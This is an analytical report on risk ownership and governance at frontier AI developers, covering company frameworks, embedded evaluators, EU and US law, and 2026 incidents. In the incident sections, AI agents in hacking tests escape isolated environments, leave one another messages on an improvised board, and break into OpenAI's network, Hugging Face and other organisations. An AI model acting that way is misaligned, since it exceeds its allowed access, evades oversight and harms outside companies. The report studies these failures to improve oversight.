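The frameworks of six large developers divide the decision quite differently. The table below describes the versions SaferAI assessed, which date from 2025. "None quoted" means SaferAI quotes no provision on the point.

| Company | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule, and what the board can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | No standing committee; internal and outside reviewers give feedback | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No power to overrule quoted; the board receives the reports and approves policy changes |
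| OpenAI | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | The Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse a decision or order a different one |
| Google DeepMind | None quoted | None quoted | An "appropriate governance function" | None quoted |
| Microsoft | None quoted | None quoted | Designated senior executives | None quoted, though internal audit covers the framework |
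| Meta | None quoted | Leaders from several disciplines, with outside experts "where relevant" | A leadership team | None quoted |
| xAI | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |

Anthropic gave the most power to a specialist, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving decisions to train or deploy relevant models and making sure that the policy had enough resources. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Anthropic also promised to create a way to take complaints about the officer to board members, and to protect the people who made them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, received the reports and the deployment decision before Anthropic went ahead, and Anthropic consulted it on changes to the policy.

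The policy gives the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the officer together. This could mean that both must consent to a release, which would give the officer a veto, or that the chief executive's view prevails when they disagree, which would make the officer an adviser. A veto would also be weaker if the chief executive could dismiss the officer for using it.

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with version 3, which dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It explained its reasons publicly and at length. SaferAI credits Anthropic for the explanation, having found that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some of their commitments without giving clear reasons. The change matters for ownership because, under the old policy, an officer who wanted to stop training a more capable model when safeguards fell short could cite a rule. Without such a rule, the officer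 has to persuade others that training should stop.

OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. In both its safety update for the Seoul summit (OpenAI, 2024) and its April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises and leadership decides. Staff give the group one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. SaferAI scored the group 90% as an advisory committee but scored OpenAI only 50% for its ability to challenge management, noting that leadership can decide without the group. Because leadership accepts the residual risk, it is the risk owner.

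The Safety and Security Committee's power to reverse leadership's decisions is the strongest check in the table. The committee can demand reports from leadership, but it can only reverse decisions it knows about, and a reversal after launch cannot undo harm already done. Critics also doubt that the directors are independent enough to use the power. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign website, nine of the eleven directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, also sit on the company's board. One of the two who do not is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The count covers the foundation's whole board, so it is only indirect evidence about the committee's independence.

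In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The company has since reorganised its Preparedness team and issued new training guidelines. It also has a separate Frontier Governance Framework that concerns its legal duties. The division between a group that advises and leaders who decide is therefore best read as OpenAI's position in 2025.

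Google DeepMind's framework became less detailed. Version 2.0 named three councils that might review a model, including an AGI Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Version 3.0 replaced their names with the "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet, but outsiders can no longer identify which committee to ask who accepted the hacking risk. xAI was vaguer still; SaferAI gave it 0% for structured risk reporting to senior management and the board.

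Campos and colleagues relied on limits written in advance to restrain an owner who wants to launch, but the limits in these frameworks leave developers a good deal of discretion. No company scored above 50% for its commitment to stop if safeguards proved inadequate. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its critical level, but that promise did not cover withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Meta's commitment applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it might not cover a dangerous model if a competitor's model were just as dangerous. Even before its 2026 revision, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

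A serious argument for such clauses is that a developer that stops alone may lose the market to a less careful one. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the others an excuse to lower theirs, and each risk owner can truthfully claim to have added very little risk.

### Outsiders inside the company

During 2026, developers began to let outsiders check more of the work behind these frameworks, after holding earlier evaluators to tighter terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR saw less in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published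 about that test.

Embedded assessors go further by working inside the company. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring them in. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described assessors who could observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also said it remained responsible for the safety of its models, so the assessors would not own the risk.

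METR's team started a month later, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian article, reported that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's publications but could still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR could comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified.

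The first results show how much the right to remove information can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR described Anthropic's right to remove information as covering "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories in Anthropic's account. Either the terms differed for this assessment or those categories are wider than they sound. METR had the right to tell readers that evidence had been removed, so they at least know it is missing.

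OpenAI's version began in November, when it signed up Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

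Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected safety tests, records of earlier runs and safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace, and it will publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused.

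Publication is more restricted. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. Apollo Research has also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently, a condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer said that managers had ignored a warning about the filter, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo Research could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limited its conclusions.

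Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the programme breaks Altman's promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

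These restrictions matter most for questions of ownership. Tests on a model can show that a filter is weak, but only conversations and internal messages are likely to show that the named owner never read the test report. Anthropic's programme is the better suited of the two to finding that out, at least on the terms the company has described.

Neither company has said that assessors can stop a training run or a release. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse leadership's decisions. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including any serious fault in an internal-only model that Transluce's public report leaves out.

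## What the law requires developers to assign

The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have no announced power to stop a release, but the European Commission's AI Office has had something close to it since August 2, 2026. The office can demand information, test a model and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The office enforces the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that only such models could cause.

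European rules also do more than American ones to separate the owner of a risk from the people who check the owner. California mostly requires a developer to describe the arrangement it has chosen, and New York has moved towards California's approach.

### The four roles in the European Code

The detailed European provisions are in the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

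Developers that sign the Code must clearly define who is responsible for systemic risks "across all levels of the organisation". They must cover four roles, which correspond closely to the three lines model and the board above it. The middle column shows what the Code accepts as sufficient for a large developer.

| Role | Who holds it | Match in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent council or board | The board |
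| Ownership, which means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or head of product, with operational managers below them | First line |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | Second line |
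| Assurance that the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and, where appropriate, outside help | Third line |

The Code therefore gives ownership to the people who build the product and not to the chief risk officer, as Schuett and Campos and colleagues do. For large developers, it is stricter than the IIA's current model, which lets one person combine first-line and second-line work. Smaller companies have simpler options, such as giving oversight mainly to a single board member.

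In the hacking case, the head of research and the head of product can still both own the risk, a split that Schuett advised against, and the Code has no rule for which of them prevails. The Code also divides the testing awkwardly, because owners manage the assessment process but the executive in the support role conducts the assessments. This makes it harder for a product head to arrange an easy test, but it leaves internal audit as the main check on the testers.

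The arrangement in the table is also optional. The Code requires a developer to allocate responsibilities clearly, but it only recommends particular executives. A developer that adopts the whole arrangement counts as having met the duty, but other developers can define the four responsibilities differently if the result suits their structure and the risks of their models.

### Resources, culture and deadlines

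Under the Code, the board and senior management must oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a role: staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The last two matter at an AI developer because even a risk officer with a large budget cannot find out much without both access to the newest model and computing time to test it.

The commitment on responsibility gives nobody a veto, so the risk officer may have only advice to give.

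Developers must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists signs of one, including:

- incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and enough independence for the staff who assess risks;
- anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so;
- internal reporting channels that people use, and reports that lead to appropriate action;
- no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

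Under these provisions, people would lose less personally by reporting a problem or delaying a launch. But the Code lists these measures as examples, so a developer that keeps its launch bonuses has not necessarily broken it.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are firmer. Except in unusual circumstances, a developer must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that escalates incidents slowly could easily miss the deadline for the initial report. If a tester knew on Monday and the chief executive heard on Friday, it would also be unclear when the company became aware.

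### Who has signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the four roles. Meta was not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

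Fewer companies have to define risk owners than the number of signatures suggests. The experts who led the drafting wrote, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have models capable enough for the chapter to apply. They also warned that legal protection for whistleblowers was incomplete and recommended a dedicated reporting channel. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool.

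### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers of the most capable models must publish a safety framework and comply with it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must cover internal governance controls, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The developer must describe the practices that ensure it follows its own procedures, but the law doesn't prescribe an owner, a risk officer or an auditor.

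Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this approach by the title of their paper, *Trust but Verify*. The state lets companies design their own risk practices, on the grounds that they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Publication also makes a vague promise easier to criticise. Still, a company that has never decided who accepts the hacking risk could probably satisfy the governance requirement by describing a review committee.

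SB 53 is more specific about escalation paths. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and violations of the law. The company must give the employee who filed a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. A director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report containing the accusation. The law also prohibits retaliation against these employees for reporting to managers or specified authorities.

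The protections' weakness is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A safety tester who finds that the filter fails in Welsh should be covered, but a sales engineer who finds the same fault during a customer demonstration may not be, unless another law protects them.

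New York came closer to requiring developers to name who is responsible. The original version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required them to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to Jones Walker, another law firm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill created broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it.

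The amendment to New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, repealed the original article and replaced it, according to the text from the New York State Senate. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its section headings cover transparency, reporting, violations and disclosure, but not whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. However, legislators modelled the changes on California's law, which contains no duty to designate senior personnel, so citing that duty as current New York law would be unsafe. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office can make further rules. Illinois has enacted its own law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*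 (2026).

Even New York's original duty concerned compliance with the Act rather than the risk itself. A general counsel could have held the post without any say over whether the model was safe to release. The European Code comes closest to requiring a risk owner in ISO's sense, because its example arrangement assigns the risk to specific executives who have power over the work, but it doesn't require the company to publish their names. SB 53 only requires developers to publish a description of the process.

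The penalties fall on companies too. The AI Office can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a negligible sum for a company that size. Neither penalty changes a product head's incentives unless the company responds through that person's pay, promotion or dismissal. Britain's Senior Managers Regime for banks, by contrast, makes named individuals accountable to the regulator.

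### OpenAI's framework beside the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both sets of rules and published in May 2026, shows how little of this allocation a developer may make public. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

OpenAI's section on allocating responsibility is less than a page long. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI does not name an owner for any of the four categories.

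| Role in the Code | What OpenAI's public framework assigns |
|---|---|
| Oversight | The board of OpenAI Ireland. Material changes to the framework also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. |
| Ownership | No executive. Two companies are responsible for legal compliance. |
| Support and monitoring | No executive. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI conducts legal and compliance reviews. |
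| Assurance | No head of audit. Outside audits cover information security, and OpenAI assesses the whole framework at least once a year. |

Oversight is the best match, although the Code's sample arrangement gives that task to a board committee or an independent body. The Irish board can presumably keep a model off the European market, since its company is the provider there. But OpenAI mentions no right for the board to halt a training run or an internal test in the United States, and a model can do damage during either.

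The hacking case shows the gap in ownership more clearly. OpenAI's highest tier for cyber offence includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. If testers thought a new model had reached this tier, the company would compare the evidence with its tiers, allow a safety margin and consider the Safety Advisory Group's advice. It would then document why the remaining risk was acceptable, or withhold the model until it had better safeguards. OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved", but doesn't specify who approves it.

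The section on amending the document does list individual posts. The heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel can all propose changes, including a new definition of the hacking risk. But the document does not specify which of them is responsible for that risk.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI lacks risk owners or has breached the Code. The Code lets developers publish a summary of their framework and remove sensitive commercial information. But they must give the AI Office the unredacted framework, including a description of how they allocate responsibility, within five business days of approving it. OpenAI describes its public text as such a summary, so the AI Office's version may well contain names or positions that the public cannot see.

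OpenAI also refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for more detail, and OpenAI (2026), which announced the new document, called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. The April 2025 version makes leadership the risk owner, which could satisfy the Code if leadership includes the executives who run research and product development. But it identifies a group rather than one accountable executive, and OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework three months after publishing the new document that relies on it.

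For California, the *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework the law requires, not a summary of another one. Its short section on responsibility may still be enough, because SB 53 requires developers to describe their governance practices but not to name an owner.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions with the developer, and to use its formal powers if those are insufficient. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining those powers, according to Mätzler. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests dealt with issues such as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not mention how developers allocate responsibility. The office may have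 asked about it anyway, since it can also request records of a developer's key decisions on risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models broke into outside organisations during summer tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or delay them until January. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced either investigation and said it was still assessing the replies.

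California's SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. By December, the state's attorney general and a state senator had introduced another bill to slow AI development and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

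The European cases may depend on whether the Act's exemption for research covers testing. Some lawyers argue that it does, while people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But if the exemption applies, the AI Office may be unable to penalise a developer for having no clear risk owner during a test, even when the model being tested attacks a real company.

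## The 2026 evaluation incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. What happened to those warnings is some of the best available evidence on whether clearer ownership of risks would make an AI developer safer.

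Most of that evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which published a technical report on the incident in August. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a longer analysis on the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The main warnings came before that period. A scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly covered May to July in a brief dated September 21, which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise.

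### From the first sighting to the shutdown

The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team | Saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another |
| June 27 | On-call response staff | Traced a security alert to a hacking test, recognised the agents' message board, and advised that the test did not have to stop |
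| July 5 | Incident responders | Discovered after an outage that agents had compromised a shared internal service, and took it offline |
| July 5–6 | Leaders of detection and response | Did not know about the message board while engineers made repairs |
| July 7 | Not identified | Restarted the hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI | Noticed the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening |
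| July 16 | Hugging Face | Announced that it had suffered an attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face | Asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI's responders | Investigated a new alert, found that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
| July 25 | OpenAI | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

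According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some stolen credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and the two companies discovered almost by accident that they were investigating the same attack.

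According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the UN panel said that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July (probably the investigation that began on July 19). That may be a fair description of May, but it understates what staff knew in June. On June 27, the staff on call knew that agents in a hacking test had improvised a message board and were using a shared service to reach parts of the network outside their test. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with a much worse problem in the same service still did not know that the message board existed.

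OpenAI doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that the June alert had an innocent explanation. Staff traced the suspicious network activity to a test designed to produce such activity, so they had no obvious reason to escalate it. An escalation path that starts only when staff think something is wrong will miss such cases.

It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required. If they could have stopped the test themselves, they accepted the remaining risk on the company's behalf, perhaps without seeing it that way. If a research manager had the final say, that manager relied on advice from people who specialised in network security rather than model behaviour. OpenAI now plans to define who may pause or terminate work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart after such an incident,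 which suggests that this was not clear in June.

OpenAI's published rules did not clearly cover the main model in the July attack. The company released its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, about two days after the internal team's first sighting. OpenAI says the framework covers models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". The main model in the attack was a research prototype used by a small number of staff, and OpenAI never meant to release it. A company could have a well-chosen owner for every product and still have no owner for a model like this.

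After OpenAI understood what had happened, it took several more days to stop everything. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still running. Whoever ordered the shutdown had the authority to do so but didn't have a complete list of what it applied to.

### Did the model cross OpenAI's own limit?

In its 2025 rules, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking ability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Several outside experts thought the model that attacked Hugging Face had reached that level. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who thought a plain reading of the rules supported that view. But Johnson also saw room for dispute, because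 the definition of critical ability refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in this attack might not have been severe enough.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but said that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review. The company stopped training the model on the day Nolan's article appeared, so the practical result was much the same as if the rule had applied. The episode still exposes a weakness in limits written beforehand, which Campos and colleagues rely on to restrain a risk owner. Such a limit has no effect until someone declares that a model has crossed it. Unless a specific person must decide by a set date whether this has happened, the company can investigate for weeks without having to obey its own rule or admit to breaking it.

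### Two pauses

OpenAI first suspended the research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At that time, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many uses of Astra, the model that OpenAI had decided on August 7 might have critical hacking ability, were also waiting for more secure computers.

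OpenAI said the August pause caused great cost and delay to its research. The pause is therefore good evidence that someone at the company can stop expensive work and is sometimes willing to. It is weaker evidence about who owns the risk, because OpenAI did not say who made the decision.

The August statement also introduced a rule that reverses the assumption behind the June decision. If automatic monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause" the work. eWeek described this as an immediate halt, which is stronger than OpenAI's wording. Because all three teams receive the alert, each may leave the unpopular decision to pause to another. In its technical report a week later, OpenAI said it was working on a way to stop tests automatically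 if nobody responded.

The second pause began a month after OpenAI announced the first. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI announced this pause on September 29, more than a week after it began, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report published later that day.

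When OpenAI staff saw unauthorised internet access in May, the work continued, but in September it led to an 11-day halt. The company had clearly become more willing to stop, but it is hard to attribute the change to clearer ownership of the risk. By September, OpenAI had much wider monitoring and had recently attacked another firm by accident, and politicians and regulators were asking questions. Almost any organisation would have been more cautious in those circumstances, whoever owned the risk.

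The September event also shows that the August changes had not fully contained OpenAI's models. A willingness to stop limits the damage when a test environment fails, but it is a poor substitute for a secure environment.

### One safety team or several

While OpenAI was investigating the attack, it changed who assessed its most severe risks. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which is based on the newspaper's report, adds that responsibility passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks.

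OpenAI denied this on August 18, telling TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. As TNW points out, both sides agree that senior staff now lead the work by subject. They disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

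Under the old structure, the company's leadership made the decision when a model reached a critical threshold, and the Preparedness team supplied much of the knowledge behind it. TNW overstated the team's power when it argued that a named team "owned that call". The reorganisation therefore changed who measures the risk more than who accepts it, although leaders will make worse decisions if they receive worse measurements.

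There is a good case for embedding risk specialists in the teams that build and test models. They see results on the day they appear, know which ones are abnormal, and can ask an engineer to change a setting without calling a meeting. TNW notes that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. The events of June fit this argument fairly well, because a specialist in model behaviour working alongside the hacking tests might have recognised that agents cooperating across separate tests had departed from the test's purpose.

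The same events also support the case for a central team. The problem began as odd behaviour in ordinary training, became a security breach and ended as an attack on another company. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit well into its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can take several kinds of specialist. If cyber risk, biology and self-improvement each had a separate owner, each owner could reasonably regard agents leaving notes for one another as someone else's responsibility. Embedded specialists may also feel pressure not to delay the next run, because they work every day with colleagues who want it to start on time.

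OpenAI is now doing some of both, as its technical report promises a more centralised process for responding to incidents. This seems a sensible compromise. Specialists near the work can measure each risk, while one office collects warnings and decides how to handle those that fit no category. It works only if the head of safety, the first person in the reporting line who oversees all three subjects, has enough time to notice such warnings and enough power over research to act on them.

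Turnover may be a bigger problem than the organisation chart. TNW reports that Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left in July as OpenAI merged safety work back into research. Dylan Scandinaro ran the Preparedness team for about five months before moving to a narrower job on self-improving AI. A new risk owner has authority from the first day but may need months to learn which old alerts to recheck.

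### The September guidelines

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run is safe enough to start or continue. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as "initial guidelines" for reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most capable models, and describes full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration.

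The journalist 卜 described the organisational part in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team writes a safety case, a structured argument that the run is safe. Someone else then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk independently, and the training team must reply. The documents then go to senior reviewers, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any reviewer can veto the run. The senior leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

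The last provision brings OpenAI closer to naming a risk owner in ISO's sense than any of its earlier public rules did. The 2025 framework refers only to "leadership", while the guidelines specify a particular executive who controls the run and whose career may suffer if it goes wrong. The effect depends on what else the performance review rewards, such as finishing a powerful model before a competitor does.

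The dissenting report is probably the most useful addition. Reviewers who read only the training team's account are likely to miss the same things, in which case three vetoes are little better than one. A report by someone who was trying to find fault gives them a second source. But its value depends on who writes it, because a junior researcher who hopes to join the next run has good reasons to find only small faults.

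The reviewers also overlap with the owners. A vice-president of research may be both the executive who answers for the run and one of the people who can veto it. Letting owners stop their own work is useful, but it should not count as an independent check. That leaves two other vetoes, and the head of safety's is weaker than it looks if that person reports to a research executive.

The guidelines also cover runs already under way. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert by a deadline, the run pauses automatically, so it does not continue just because everyone assumed a colleague would respond. If someone finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relied on that safety case.

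An automatic pause that takes effect only when nobody answers an alert would not have helped on June 27, because staff responded to that alert, investigated it and wrongly decided to carry on. OpenAI's August rule is better suited to the June case, since the alarm was real and nobody could have proved it false within half an hour. But somebody would first have had to classify the alert as serious enough for the rule to apply.

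### What was in practice by November

In late September, according to 卜, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. Its technical controls have since become much more concrete. On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to the list of posts on its *Safety* page. With a better inventory of running work, the company might have avoided the version it found on July 29.

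OpenAI went further in its statement of November 18, saying that it now trains its most capable models without live internet access and that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, and it required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

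The 35 seconds is a measurable number of the kind Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for, but it covers only the time after somebody gives the order. In the summer, the slow part was reaching the decision, because 22 days passed between the June alert and the one that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

There is less evidence about the human side. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many runs its reviewers have vetoed, how many safety cases changed after a dissenting report, or whether anyone's performance review has suffered. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the safety cases programme, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

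### Anthropic and the outside supplier

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems.

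The environment for these tests involved an outside supplier. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic attributed the internet connection to a misconfiguration. It does not seem to be publicly known which company, let alone which person, was supposed to check the connection before a test began.

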